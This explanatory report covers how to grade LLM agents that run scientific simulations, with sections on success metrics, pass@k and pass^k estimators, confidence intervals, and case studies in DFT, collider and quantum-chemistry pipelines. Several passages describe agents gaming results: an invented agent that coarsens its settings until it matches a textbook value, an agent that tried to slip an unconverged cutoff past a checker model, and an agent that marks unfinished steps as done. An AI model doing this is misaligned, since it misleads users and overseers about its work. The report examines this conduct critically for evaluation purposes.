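# Judging AI agents that run scientific simulations by their results and by how they got them

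## What a simulation agent does and what there is to grade

A simulation agent is a large language model that operates scientific simulation software. It writes the input files, starts the program, reads the output and decides what to do next, until it reports an answer or gives up. Research groups have built such agents for chemistry, materials science, physics and engineering. They are hard to evaluate because a calculation that the agent set up wrongly can still produce a number that looks right, and an agent that succeeds today may fail on the same task tomorrow. A grader can judge the results or the steps that led to them, and the two verdicts sometimes differ.

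### What goes into a simulator and what comes out

A scientific simulator is a program that solves the equations of a physical theory for a case the user describes. Most examples in this section come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for computing the properties of molecules and solids from their electron density. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) put the field's output at more than 15,000 papers a year.

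The user of a DFT program supplies text files that, for a crystal, list the atoms and their positions. The files also specify a functional, which is an approximate formula for the one part of the electrons' interaction energy that nobody knows exactly, and usually a pseudopotential, which is a smoothed stand-in for each atom's nucleus and inner electrons. The rest of the input is numerical settings, two of which matter here. The energy cutoff limits how much fine detail the program can represent in the electrons' waves, and the k-point mesh sets how densely the program samples the electron states of the repeating crystal. Finer settings take more computing time and bring the answer closer to what the chosen functional implies.

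The program then guesses an electron density, calculates the forces this density exerts on the electrons, updates the density and repeats until successive rounds agree. Physicists call this the self-consistent field (SCF) cycle. The program outputs a total energy, the forces on the atoms and a log with any warnings. Finding the quantity the user wants often takes several such calculations. To find a crystal's lattice constant, the edge length of its repeating cube, one computes the energy at a series of cube sizes, fits a curve and reads off the size with the lowest energy.

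### The agent's loop

In *DREAMS*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a team of agents a one-sentence request for the lattice constant of a named crystal. For lithium, the agents drew up an 18-step plan. They built the crystal, picked a pseudopotential, ran one series of calculations with different cutoffs and another with different k-point meshes, computed energies at a range of cube sizes, fitted a curve to them and wrote a report. They completed the plan without revising it.

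On harder tasks, the agent has to revise its calculations and run them again. When calculations of carbon monoxide on a platinum surface failed to converge, one of the agents read the input, output and error files and proposed changes. It suggested lowering the fraction of new density blended in at each SCF round from 0.7 to 0.3, because charge was sloshing back and forth. It also suggested raising the limit on rounds to 300, since the calculation had still been making progress when it stopped at 200. *LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle of generating, running, inspecting, repairing and rerunning as the automation of a "familiar human trial-and-error workflow".

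A tool call is a request the agent makes to outside software, and the trace is the ordered record of calls, arguments, outputs, errors and messages. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a short trace in which an agent had to choose the best of four candidate molecules for a binding pocket. One call failed because a parameter was missing, so the agent supplied it. The agent named a molecule after 12 steps and 20 tool calls, and someone who reads only that answer learns nothing about the earlier calls.

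### Runs, attempts and the success ratio

A run is one independent execution of the whole task from a clean start. An attempt is one try at a calculation inside a run. The agents in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* (2025) built 18 structures, each with a single metal atom on a copper surface. They built each structure ten times, for a total of 180 runs, and a run could take up to three attempts to reach a correct geometry. In one run with osmium, the agents first built two copper layers where the user had asked for six. On the second attempt they got the layers right but placed a carbon monoxide molecule upside down. The third structure was correct, so the run counts as one success after three attempts.

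Papers use these words inconsistently. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, use "trials" to mean independent runs with the same prompt, while the trials in what Vegh and colleagues call "trial-and-repair" are attempts within one run. Readers therefore have to check whether the agent was reset between trials. Lee and Rondinelli (2026), in *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, report that their agent resolved 75% of its targets within seven attempts. That figure includes successes reached by retrying, so it doesn't measure how often a fresh run would succeed.

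The success ratio is the fraction of runs that pass a stated test of success. Over N runs it is (1/N) Σ S_i, where S_i is 1 if run i passes and 0 if it fails. Shen and colleagues apply the same formula to N different tasks, scoring a task 1 only if every sub-question in it is right. A ratio of 40% over tasks could mean that the agent always solves the same 40% of tasks and never the rest, or that it solves every task 40% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated runs of the same task, which also yield pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. Early reports on simulation agents seldom included repeated runs. They showed what an agent had managed to do, and Park and colleagues still found evaluations "largely qualitative".

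Outcome grading scores the final answer or files, while process grading scores the steps in the trace. In the benchmark of Vegh and colleagues, three language models each worked through 44 DFT tasks, and all 132 runs reproduced their reference values. The traces show that 119 runs succeeded with the first plan that cleared the automatic checks, while 13 needed a round of repair. To count as a success, a run also had to produce correct intermediate files and link its stages properly.

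Grading the process is difficult because a task may have several sound routes. For this reason, Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues (2026) rejected a fully automatic scheme for their quantum-chemistry benchmark in *El Agente Quntur*. Human experts instead graded five runs of each task against a rubric covering planning, geometry, input and execution, and final analysis. Comparing the lengths of solutions takes less work. Shen and colleagues multiply each success by L/max(P, L), where L is the number of steps in an expert's solution and P is the number the agent took. This penalizes agents that repeat themselves, but it would also penalize an agent for running an extra convergence test.

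### Five levels of success

"The run succeeded" can mean at least five things:

1. The program ran. It finished without crashing and wrote its output.
2. The numerical method converged. The SCF cycle settled, and finer settings would no longer change the answer appreciably.
3. The setup matches the request: the right material, structure, functional and conditions.
4. The result agrees with a reference value, a trusted answer from an experiment or from an expert's calculation.
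5. The explanation holds. What the agent writes about the result is true, and the calculation supports it.

A program can run to the end without converging. Quantum ESPRESSO, the DFT package behind *DREAMS*, has an option that lets a geometry optimisation continue when the SCF cycle has not converged, and one of the agents recommended it for intermediate steps. Convergence can also fail across a series of calculations even when each one appears sound. In the platinum study, the agents tried energy cutoffs from 40 to 80 rydberg, and the result was still changing by more than the permitted threshold at the top of that range.

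A converged calculation may also not be the one the user asked for. The SCF cycle can converge with a carbon monoxide molecule upside down, because nothing in the equations rules out that orientation. Vegh and colleagues mention that a geometry file left over from an earlier stage can also invalidate a result, even though the solver finishes normally.

A faithful setup may still disagree with a reference. Experiments find carbon monoxide on top of a single platinum atom, but DFT with common functionals puts it in the hollow between three. The agents of Wang and colleagues calculated an energy difference of 0.1078 electronvolts between the two sites, and a human expert got 0.108, so the run passes when graded against the expert's result but fails when graded against experiment. A claim that a result "agrees with the reference" therefore needs to name the reference.

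An agent can compute the right number and explain it wrongly. Suppose it computes a lattice constant slightly above the measured one, as usually happens with the functional in the next example, and attributes the difference to the laboratory crystal having been warm. *Assessing the Performance of Recent Density Functionals for Bulk Solids* (Csonka, Perdew and colleagues, 2009) shows why this is backwards. The calculation describes atoms at rest, but heat expands a real crystal, and so does the vibration that atoms keep even at absolute zero. Correcting the measured value for both effects makes it smaller and widens the gap.

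A run can also miss a lower level and still reach a higher one. Wang and colleagues ran their system on the platinum problem with its safety checks switched off. The answer came within 0.2% of the expert's value, although only 81% of the 26 essential steps had succeeded. The tests of slab thickness and vacuum spacing had not converged, so the agent had picked settings that seemed reasonable. The errors then partly cancelled in the final subtraction. With the checks on, all 26 steps succeeded and the error was 0.1%, but the run used roughly 13 times as many input tokens. Someone grading only the outcomes would compare errors of 0.2% and 0.1%, and might well conclude that the checks weren't worth the money. Park and colleagues use "silent error" for a mistake that leaves a finished simulation with a plausible but physically wrong result, and "loud error" for one that is apparent.

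### Three invented runs on silicon

The runs in this example are invented, but the reference values are real. The task is to compute silicon's lattice constant with the widely used Perdew-Burke-Ernzerhof (PBE) functional.

The measured lattice constant of silicon is 5.431 ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre), as given in *Lattice strain at c-Si surfaces* (2014). PBE makes most solids slightly too large, by 1.4% on average over the 18 solids that Csonka and colleagues compared. For silicon, the human experts whose figures Wang and colleagues used as a reference obtained 5.476 Å with PBE. *Ab initio calculation of energy levels for phosphorus donors in silicon* (2016) gives 5.4575 Å, using a set of localised orbitals. *Assessment of a nonempirical semilocal density functional on solids and surfaces* (Mo, Car and colleagues, 2016) lists 5.490 Å, using orbitals of another type, and *Iterative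 minimization in reduced density matrix functional theory for periodic systems* (2026) gives the equivalent of 5.49 Å on a modest 4×4×4 mesh. Lejaeghere and colleagues found that published PBE values for silicon had once spread over 0.05 Å, but that recent codes with properly converged settings agree within 0.01 Å. The converged PBE value is near 5.47 Å.

In Run A, the agent refines the cutoff and then the mesh until the energy changes by less than a thousandth of an electronvolt per atom, fits the curve and reports 5.47 Å. Run B crashes immediately because the path to the pseudopotential file is wrong, and then again because a keyword is misspelt. The agent corrects each error and then follows the same steps as in Run A. In Run C, the agent also gets 5.47 Å at first, but it recalls the textbook value of 5.43 Å and suspects a fault. It tries a coarser mesh and then lower cutoffs until the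 fit gives 5.43 Å, and reports excellent agreement with experiment.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported value | 5.47 Å | 5.47 Å | 5.43 Å |
| Crashes | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Distance from converged PBE (5.47 Å) | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Distance from experiment (5.43 Å) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Reason for stopping | Finer settings changed nothing | Finer settings changed nothing | The number matched the textbook |

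A tolerance of 1% passes all three runs, whichever reference the grader picks. But Run C's figure of 5.43 Å is an artefact, because PBE does not give that value for silicon and the agent reached it by making the calculation worse. A stricter tolerance helps only with the right reference. At 0.2% around the experimental value, only Run C passes. At 0.2% around the PBE value, the grader correctly fails only Run C, but an agent with Run C's habits could have looked up 5.47 Å and adjusted its calculation to match. Counting errors in the trace is no better, because it penalises Run B.

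A 1% tolerance can hide a meaningful discrepancy, as one published result shows. The agents of Wang and colleagues reported a PBE lattice constant of 5.4392 Å for silicon, which is 0.67% below the experts' value and closer to the measured one. The gap of 0.037 Å between the agents' and experts' values is more than three times the spread among converged modern codes. Nothing suggests that the agents were aiming for the measured value, and a different pseudopotential might explain the gap, but the percentage error alone cannot establish the cause.

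### Reasons for changing and for stopping

Run B's crashes are ordinary. Vegh and colleagues collect failure rates from large DFT campaigns that involved no language model. In one database project, 67.4% of workflows completed on first execution, and 14.5% failed despite automated error handling. In a difficult screen of transition-metal compounds, only 22% of 6,336 geometry optimisations produced an acceptable structure. Even when nothing fails, some calculations have to be repeated on finer meshes and the results compared, because nobody knows in advance how fine a mesh a new material needs.

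So a high number of attempts is only weak evidence against a run. Run B and Run C differ in why the agent made each change. A wrong file path is an error whatever lattice constant the run produces, but the agent in Run C coarsened the mesh only because of the answer this produced. Wang and colleagues enforce a related distinction when their agents compare energies. Settings that only affect how the SCF cycle converges may differ between calculations, but settings that change the physical result must stay the same.

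An agent can also get nearer to experiment honestly, by changing the functional and saying so. *Lattice strain at c-Si surfaces* tested three options against the measured lattice constant before the main calculations, and PBEsol, a revision of PBE for solids, came closest. Mo and colleagues list a PBEsol lattice constant of 5.442 Å. In this example, an agent that switched to PBEsol and reported it would have departed from the request, but readers of its report would know about the change.

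An agent's reason for stopping needs the same scrutiny. When the cutoff test on platinum had not converged at 80 rydberg, the agents of Wang and colleagues tried to get 80 recorded as a computed result by passing it through a calculator tool, first unchanged and then multiplied by 1.0. A second language model, which checked each call, blocked both attempts. In a later, longer test, the cutoff converged at 95 rydberg. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) leaves the decision to ordinary code, which tests for convergence arithmetically before the agent has any input and refuses every proposal that would reduce the amount of computation. That rule would have blocked Run C, since a coarser mesh and a lower cutoff both require less computation.

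## What ten runs of a particle-collision pipeline can show

In *HEPTAPOD*, Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) ran the same task ten times with each of two versions of an agent that simulates particle collisions. One version succeeded seven times and the other never did.

### The leptoquark task

A leptoquark is a hypothetical particle that, in this study, decays into an electron and a quark. Colliding protons would produce leptoquarks in pairs, so each simulated collision, or event, ends with an electron, a positron and two jets. Jets are the sprays of particles that quarks turn into. If a jet and an electron or positron came from the same leptoquark, their energies and momenta give its mass. There are two ways to pair the jets with the electron and positron. Menzo and colleagues choose the pairing whose two computed masses are closest, and record the smaller mass. Over thousands of events,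 the recorded values should form a peak at the leptoquark's true mass.

The agent had to produce this peak for leptoquarks of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of particle mass). That takes a chain of programs:

1. FeynRules converts a description of the new particle into a model directory that other programs can read.
2. MadGraph generates collisions at each mass, in terms of quarks, gluons and electrons.
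3. Pythia adds radiation and turns the quarks and gluons into particles that a detector could see.
4. A clustering algorithm groups those particles into jets.
5. Analysis code pairs electrons with jets and computes the masses, which the agent then plots.

Both versions of the agent used OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-120B and started with the same request, a valid model file, and valid configuration files for MadGraph and Pythia. The tool-assisted version had a ready-made tool for each program and for common analysis steps. These tools check the agent's arguments before running and return results in a fixed format. The core-only version had a command line, file access and Python. To keep the comparison fair, Menzo and colleagues also gave it the programs' locations and working recipes for launching them.

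### Six stages and a measure of partial progress

The graders looked for files containing the right physics, whatever command had produced them and whatever their format.

| Stage | Weight | What the run must have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.10 | A valid model directory |
| Collisions | 0.15 | At least 100 events from MadGraph |
| Showering | 0.10 | At least 100 events from Pythia |
| Jet clustering | 0.10 | At least 100 events with jets |
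| Reconstruction | 0.05 | At least 50 mass values |
| Correct mass | 0.50 | Peaks within 10% of all three masses, and a plot |

A run succeeds if it passes all six stages. The thresholds are lenient, since the request is for 10,000 events and 100 are enough to pass under the rubric.

Menzo and colleagues also define "reach", which gives credit for partial progress. It is Σ w_i × (S_1 × S_2 × … × S_i), where w_i is the weight of stage i and S_i is 1 if the run passed that stage and 0 if not. A stage therefore counts only if the run also passed every stage before it. A run that completes the chain but gets the masses wrong has a reach of 0.5.

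All ten tool-assisted runs completed the chain and seven had the right peaks, for an average reach of 0.85. Among the core-only runs, four got as far as computing masses, one produced only the model directory and five passed no stage. The core-only average was 0.21.

Menzo and colleagues give two causes for the core-only failures. Without the tools, the agent had to send whole scripts inside its tool calls as JSON, a text format with strict punctuation rules that the model often broke. The software then returned the error and let the agent retry up to twice. Nine of the ten runs had at least one such failure, and about half of these failures were fatal. In the runs that got past these errors, the agent computed the masses incorrectly, and the distributions were empty or collapsed to zero.

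The paper does not explain why three of the tool-assisted runs failed, and counting errors would not have identified them. The failed runs had no formatting errors, while two runs that did have them still succeeded. The number of tool calls would not have identified the failures either, because the successful runs made 27 to 64 calls and the failed runs made 29 to 36.

Ten runs of each version are enough to show that the tools helped. Seven of the twenty runs succeeded, all of them with the tools. If the tools had made no difference, the chance of all seven successes being tool-assisted would have been 1 in 646. How the tools helped is less clear. The request does not define the mass that the agent should plot, but one of the tools has the pairing rule built in. The core-only agent therefore lacked information about the physics as well as a convenient interface, although empty distributions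 suggest more basic mistakes than a wrong pairing rule.

### Deriving pass@k and pass^k

Suppose each fresh run succeeds independently with probability p. Then the probability of at least one success in k runs (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the probability that all k runs succeed (pass^k) is p^k.

Nobody knows p, so evaluators have to estimate both quantities from N runs with c successes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, worked out how to do this for pass@k. Imagine picking k of the N runs at random. There are C(N,k) possible groups, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. A group contains no success only if all its members come from the N − c failures, and there are C(N−c,k) such groups. So

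pass@k = 1 − C(N−c,k) / C(N,k).

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, proposed pass^k and estimated it in the same way. A group consists entirely of successes only if all its members come from the c successful runs, so

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(N,k).

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. The runs in any particular group of k all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected share of groups in which every run fails is also (1 − p)^k. By the same argument, the expected share of groups in which every run succeeds is p^k.

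For the tool-assisted agent, with c = 7 and N = 10:

- pass@2 = 1 − 3/45 = 0.93
- pass@3 = 1 − 1/120 = 0.99
- pass^2 = 21/45 = 0.47
- pass^3 = 35/120 = 0.29

Putting 0.7 straight into the formulas for known p gives inaccurate estimates: 0.97 for pass@3 and 0.34 for pass^3. This amounts to picking runs with replacement, so one run can count several times in the same group.

So a paper can report the same seven successes as 99% or as 29%. Neither figure gives more information than "seven out of ten". *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) calls reporting pass@k for a single problem "rather pointless" for this reason.

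The estimate of pass@k reaches exactly 1 at k = 4, because only three of the ten runs failed and any four must include a success. Four new runs could still all fail. The chance of that is 0.8% if the true success rate is 70%, and 13% if it is 40%. When Menzo and colleagues write that pass@k "reaches unity within a few attempts", they are describing their sample of ten. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula requires the number of runs to be reasonably large relative to k.

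Small samples distort pass^k as well. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. Its pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten avoids both failures. The paper interprets this figure as the chance that eight users in a row are well served, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% would serve eight users in a row well 17% of the time.

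### Knowing which run succeeded

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which of the k runs succeeded. Chen and colleagues wrote that the metric assumes an "oracle" that picks the best answer. When their model wrote 100 programs for each problem and they used unit tests to pick one, it solved 77.5% of the problems. When they instead picked the program to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% it solved with a single program.

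A simulation of something unknown has no unit tests for its answer. If an agent is 70% reliable, at least one of three runs will be right 97% of the time, but that doesn't help a user who gets three different peaks choose between them. Accepting a result only when two runs agree would give the right answer 78% of the time, and could give a wrong one if two runs shared a mistake.

The leptoquark benchmark has a reference value because the agent simulates particles whose masses are already known. The masses are in the agent's input files, and the MadGraph tool returns them with each set of events. Physicists often test an analysis by checking that it recovers a known input value, and there is nothing improper about the agent seeing that value. The agent or its user can compare the peaks with the input masses and discard a bad run, so pass@k has a practical meaning for this task. The known masses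 also make the three tool-assisted failures more striking, because each of those runs ended with wrong masses even though the right ones were in its input files.

The drawback is that the agent could also work backwards from the answer. It could adjust its event selection until the peaks fell in the right places, much as the agent in the invented Run C coarsened its mesh, or simply draw a histogram with peaks there. The rubric makes outright fabrication harder by requiring files from every earlier stage, but its published criteria do not require the final masses to have come from those files. Nothing in the paper suggests that the agent cheated in any run. In a stricter test, someone else would generate the events at an undisclosed mass and ask the agent to find it. That would also be closer to a real search for a new particle, where nobody knows the mass in advance.

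### How much ten runs say about the success rate

Seven successes in ten runs are compatible with a wide range of true success rates. A 95% confidence interval expresses this range, using a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 is a good choice for success ratios.

The idea is to test every possible success rate p against the data. If the true rate is p, the observed ratio in n runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The Wilson interval contains each p for which the observed ratio, p̂, lies within z = 1.96 of these standard deviations. Solving for p gives the two ends:

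[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With 7 successes in 10 runs, this is (0.892 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 40% to 89%. For a perfect record, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), so 10 out of 10 gives about 72% to 100%. The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), would give 100% to 100%, which wrongly rules out any chance of failure.

The uncertainty in p carries over to pass@k and pass^k. The ranges in this table come from putting the two ends of the Wilson interval into the formulas that apply when p is known.

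| k | pass@k from 7/10 | Compatible range | pass^k from 7/10 | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40–0.89 | 0.70 | 0.40–0.89 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.64–0.99 | 0.47 | 0.16–0.80 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.78–0.999 | 0.29 | 0.06–0.71 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.87–0.9999 | 0.17 | 0.02–0.63 |

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Ten were plenty to distinguish seven successes from none, but too few to distinguish seven from nine, for which the interval is 60% to 98%. Showing that an agent succeeds more than 90% of the time, with the lower end of the interval above 90%, takes 35 runs without a failure. The same test takes 73 runs for 95% and 381 for 99%. Many simulations are too expensive to run that many times.

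A single run of each system is a poor basis for comparing them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a lead of 0.054 in one run that shrank to 0.0035, with an interval that included zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that success ratios from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted even when the model's "temperature" was set to 0, which turns off its random choice of words.

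### Repeating one task and running many tasks once

In *ChemGraph-XANES*, Grizzi, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran three tasks ten times each, also at temperature 0. Their agent computes X-ray absorption spectra, which chemists use to work out how the atoms around a chosen element are arranged. The agent succeeded in all ten runs of two tasks, one where the request named a compound and one where it pointed to a structure file. It succeeded in nine of ten runs of the remaining task, which was to look up a default energy range in the simulator's manual and use it for titanium dioxide and iron oxide.

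The three different tasks together give 29 out of 30, with a Wilson interval of about 83% to 99%, but this interval describes an equal mix of the three. For someone who only needs the manual lookup, only ten runs are relevant, and the interval is 60% to 98%.

The trace of the failed run is more informative than either interval. The agent found the right energy range in the manual and used it correctly, as it did in all ten runs. It then retrieved 14 structures of titanium dioxide from a database. In the successful runs, it had selected the one with the lowest energy. It started one calculation and hit an error, apparently from trying to process a second structure in the same folder. The iron oxide calculation finished normally. The request did not specify which form of titanium dioxide to use, so a more specific request might well prevent this failure.

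The same ambiguity affects runs that count as successes. A run passed if it produced a readable spectrum for each material from inputs containing the requested settings, whether or not the spectrum was accurate. One request named only titanium dioxide, and in the calculation that Grizzi and colleagues publish for it, the agent used anatase, the lowest-energy form in the database. Rutile is the stable form under ordinary conditions, and Grizzi and colleagues note that common DFT methods can rank the two wrongly. A user studying rutile would have received a spectrum of the wrong crystal from a run that counted as a success.

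Vegh and colleagues took the opposite approach with LatticeMind. They tried each of 44 tasks once per language model, and all 132 runs succeeded. For each model they report a Wilson interval of 92% to 100%, which they explain reflects variation between tasks and does not measure how often the same task would succeed if repeated. The interval supports a statement such as "on tasks like these, the agent will usually succeed", provided that new tasks resemble the 44, which they made by altering tutorials and standard examples.

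There is little evidence about any one of the 44 tasks. If one task failed half the time and the rest never did, a model would still have an even chance of a perfect score. A task that is easy for one model is probably easy for the others, so pooling the three models' results (132 out of 132, with a lower limit of 97%) provides less evidence than 132 separate tasks would. Vegh and colleagues repeated 23 of the tasks three times with one model, and all 69 runs passed. This makes frequent failures unlikely across the set, but three successes out of three on a single task have a Wilson interval of 44% to 100%.

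With several tasks and several runs of each, pass@k and pass^k do show something the average doesn't, which is how much an agent's reliability differs between tasks. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, an agent based on GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single run. If each task had a 61% chance of success, the agent would succeed on all eight runs of a task only 2% of the time. The measured rate, pass^8, was about 25%, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent attempted 107 operations-research tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time.

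An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more repeats. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) studied this choice for programs that a model writes in one go. Repeating the same problems could narrow the interval around the average score by at most 23%, so the paper recommends running each problem two or three times and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. It warns that agents using tools need separate study, and its advice concerns average scores over many problems. A laboratory that plans to run one pipeline every day needs to know how often that pipeline fails, and it can't learn that from more tasks.

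### Inside one successful run

Menzo and colleagues also publish a shortened transcript of the tool-assisted agent. It is a demonstration, and they do not say whether it is one of the ten graded runs. The agent inspects its files, writes a to-do list and runs FeynRules, MadGraph and Pythia in turn. It clusters the jets for the first two masses but marks jet clustering as done for all three. Later it calls a tool to select jets for the third mass, and the tool returns an error because the file does not exist. The agent runs the missing clustering step, repeats the calculations that depended on it and finishes the plot.

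A success ratio would count this run the same as one without a slip. The agent deserves some credit for the recovery, but it noticed the omission only because a file was missing. If an old jet file had been in the same place, the tool would have accepted it, and the agent might have plotted the wrong events for the third mass without getting an error message.

Two other slips in the transcript caused no error. The user had asked for "experimental cuts", meaning limits that exclude particles a real detector would miss or measure badly. The agent's first to-do list includes such limits on momentum and angle, but the revised list omits them, and no call in the transcript applies them. The list also defines the mass incorrectly, as the smallest value from any pairing of an electron with a jet. Such a pairing may combine products of two different leptoquarks. The analysis tool applied the correct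 rule, but the final list still contains the wrong definition, marked as done.

The agent concludes that the peaks move upward as the leptoquark mass increases, "demonstrating successful reconstruction". Comparing each peak with the mass in the input file would be a stronger check, but the agent never does this in the transcript. The peaks in the published histogram are at the right masses, so the run would pass the benchmark's rubric despite the missing cuts and the wrong definition.

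## Quantum chemistry calculations retried until they succeed

The leptoquark agent started fresh ten times, and each run counted separately. In Lee and Rondinelli's study, an agent could try the same quantum-chemistry calculation up to eight times, and a success on any attempt counted. When given the published recipes, the agent reproduced 67.7% of 558 published energies, with an average error of 0.023 electronvolts (eV). Interpreting both figures requires knowing how the study treated retries and missing answers.

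### Excited states and active spaces

When a molecule absorbs light, its electrons move into a state of higher energy. The vertical transition energy is the gap between the ground state and an excited state with the atoms held still. Experiments rarely measure this directly, because atoms vibrate, so chemists usually test their methods against very accurate calculations. Loos, Boggio-Pasqua and colleagues (2025) collected 1,489 vertical transition energies in *The QUEST Database of Highly-Accurate Excitation Energies* and consider most of them accurate to within 0.05 eV.

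Each orbital holds at most two electrons. Simple methods start from a single arrangement of electrons in orbitals, but in many excited states several arrangements matter about equally. The complete active space self-consistent field method (CASSCF) handles these states by including many arrangements. The user picks a few electrons and orbitals, called the active space, and the program includes every allowed arrangement of those electrons among those orbitals while also adjusting the orbitals' shapes. A further step, NEVPT2, adds an approximate correction for the electron interactions that the active space leaves out.

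Picking the active space takes judgement. For pyrimidine, a ring with two nitrogen atoms, the agents in a later study by Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues picked ten electrons in eight orbitals, with one orbital on each nitrogen and six spread around the ring. The excitation may be missing from the calculation if the user omits an important orbital, but the computation needed rises steeply if the user includes too many. The user also decides how many states the program should optimise the orbitals for at once, which chemists call state averaging.

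These calculations can easily go wrong without an error message. While adjusting the orbitals, the program can replace a chosen orbital in the active space with an unwanted one and still converge. It then prints a plausible energy for the wrong excited state.

### The ladder and the checks

The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and worked on 84 molecules from QUEST. Lee and Rondinelli gave it three levels of information:

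- **Baseline:** the molecular structures, the manual for the ORCA simulation program and a database of active spaces from other literature.
- **Decision:** the same, plus a "decision ladder" that explains how to diagnose and fix common failures.
- **Replication:** everything published with QUEST, including the active spaces and state-averaging settings.

The decision ladder lists rules in order of priority, starting with those for obvious errors, such as a crashed job or a calculation that does not converge. Next come rules for calculations that converged on the wrong state, used too small an active space or strongly disagree with the literature. Another rule concerns Rydberg states, in which an electron moves into a large, diffuse orbital far from the atoms. The agent may overrule this advice, but must say what it is overruling and why, and cite evidence in the output that someone else could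 check.

The agent also had to make four checks before it accepted a converged calculation:

1. The CASSCF energy should generally be below the energy from the simpler Hartree-Fock method, which uses one arrangement of electrons.
2. No single arrangement should dominate the ground state much more than in the agent's sound calculations of the same molecule. If one does, the active space is contributing little.
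3. The orbitals in the active space should have the intended symmetries and chemical character.
4. The agent must look up the numbering of orbitals and arrangements again at every decision, because the program can reorder them between calculations.

These checks give the agent reasons to retry that do not depend on whether the answer looks right, because none of them compares the result with a reference energy. The agent in the invented Run C had no such reasons.

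For each molecule, the agent recorded every decision and its reasoning in an audit log that it could add to but not edit. Readers could use such a log to see whether the agent abandoned a calculation because an orbital had escaped or because the energy looked wrong. The September 2026 preprint has only a placeholder where the link to the data should be, so readers cannot check this.

### Coverage and error

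| | Baseline | Decision | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energies found, out of 558 | 139 | 246 | 378 |
| Coverage | 24.9% | 44.1% | 67.7% |
| Mean error | 0.373 eV | 0.339 eV | 0.023 eV |
| Calculations submitted | 131 | 576 | 2,459 |
| Calculations per energy found | 0.9 | 2.3 | 6.5 |

Coverage is the share of requested energies for which the agent delivered a usable, identified answer. Lee and Rondinelli counted an energy only if they could verify that it belonged to the same excited state as the reference, and a match based only on the order of the energies was not enough. This rule is sensible. Accepted matches had errors as large as 3.97 eV, so they were clearly not chosen for being close to the reference.

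The mean error covers only these verified matches, so an agent that answered one easy question perfectly and failed the other 557 would have a mean error of zero. The replication figure of 0.023 eV likewise excludes the 180 energies the agent did not reproduce.

Even the modest fall in mean error from 0.373 to 0.339 eV is misleading, because the two averages cover different sets of energies. For the 109 energies that the agent found both with and without the ladder, the mean error was higher with it (0.268 eV) than without it (0.242 eV). The baseline agent also found 30 energies that the agent with the ladder did not, and these raised its average. The published averages imply a mean error of about 0.85 eV for those 30.

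The ladder improved coverage. The agent obtained 57 of the 124 Rydberg energies, up from 6, and 14 of the 30 double excitations, in which two electrons move, up from 0. The share of all 558 energies that the agent found to within 0.5 eV, a measure that combines coverage and error, rose from 21% to 36%.

Some of this gain may come from extra attempts, since the agent with the ladder ran more than four times as many calculations. A fairer test of the ladder's advice would let the baseline agent run as many calculations.

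Another way to combine the two measures is to penalise missing answers. *Performance of Automatic Active Space Selection for Electronic Excitation Energies* (2025) tested a conventional program that picks active spaces by fixed rules. When a calculation failed, the study counted the whole reference energy as the error, as if the program had answered zero. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues applied this convention to six versions of the program on 32 energies. Ignoring failures, the best version had a mean error of 0.455 eV and another had 0.459 eV. But the first version had failed three times, and the penalty raised its mean error to 0.786 eV. The other had never failed, so its error stayed at 0.459 eV.

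The penalty is somewhat arbitrary, because a missing answer usually does less harm than a wrong one. A chemist can send a flagged failure to an expert, but may unknowingly use a wrong energy in later work. Reporting coverage and error side by side avoids the need to choose a penalty.

### What the replication cost

In the replication test, the agent had to reproduce about 500 distinct setups, each with its own active space and state averaging. It reproduced 210 of them (42%) on the first attempt and nine (2%) on the eighth. Another 114 (23%) reached the limit of eight attempts.

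The paper's headline figure of 75% within seven attempts is a share of all target configurations, as the abstract says. The results section instead calls it a share of successful reproductions and adds that 77% of these came within eight attempts. That cannot be right, because the agent never made a ninth attempt, so all its successes came within eight. The published percentages also fit QUEST's total of 502 distinct setups. Subtracting the 114 that hit the cap leaves 388 successes, or 77% of 502, and subtracting the nine that succeeded on the eighth attempt leaves 379, or 75%. As a share of the 388 successes, the figure would be 98%.

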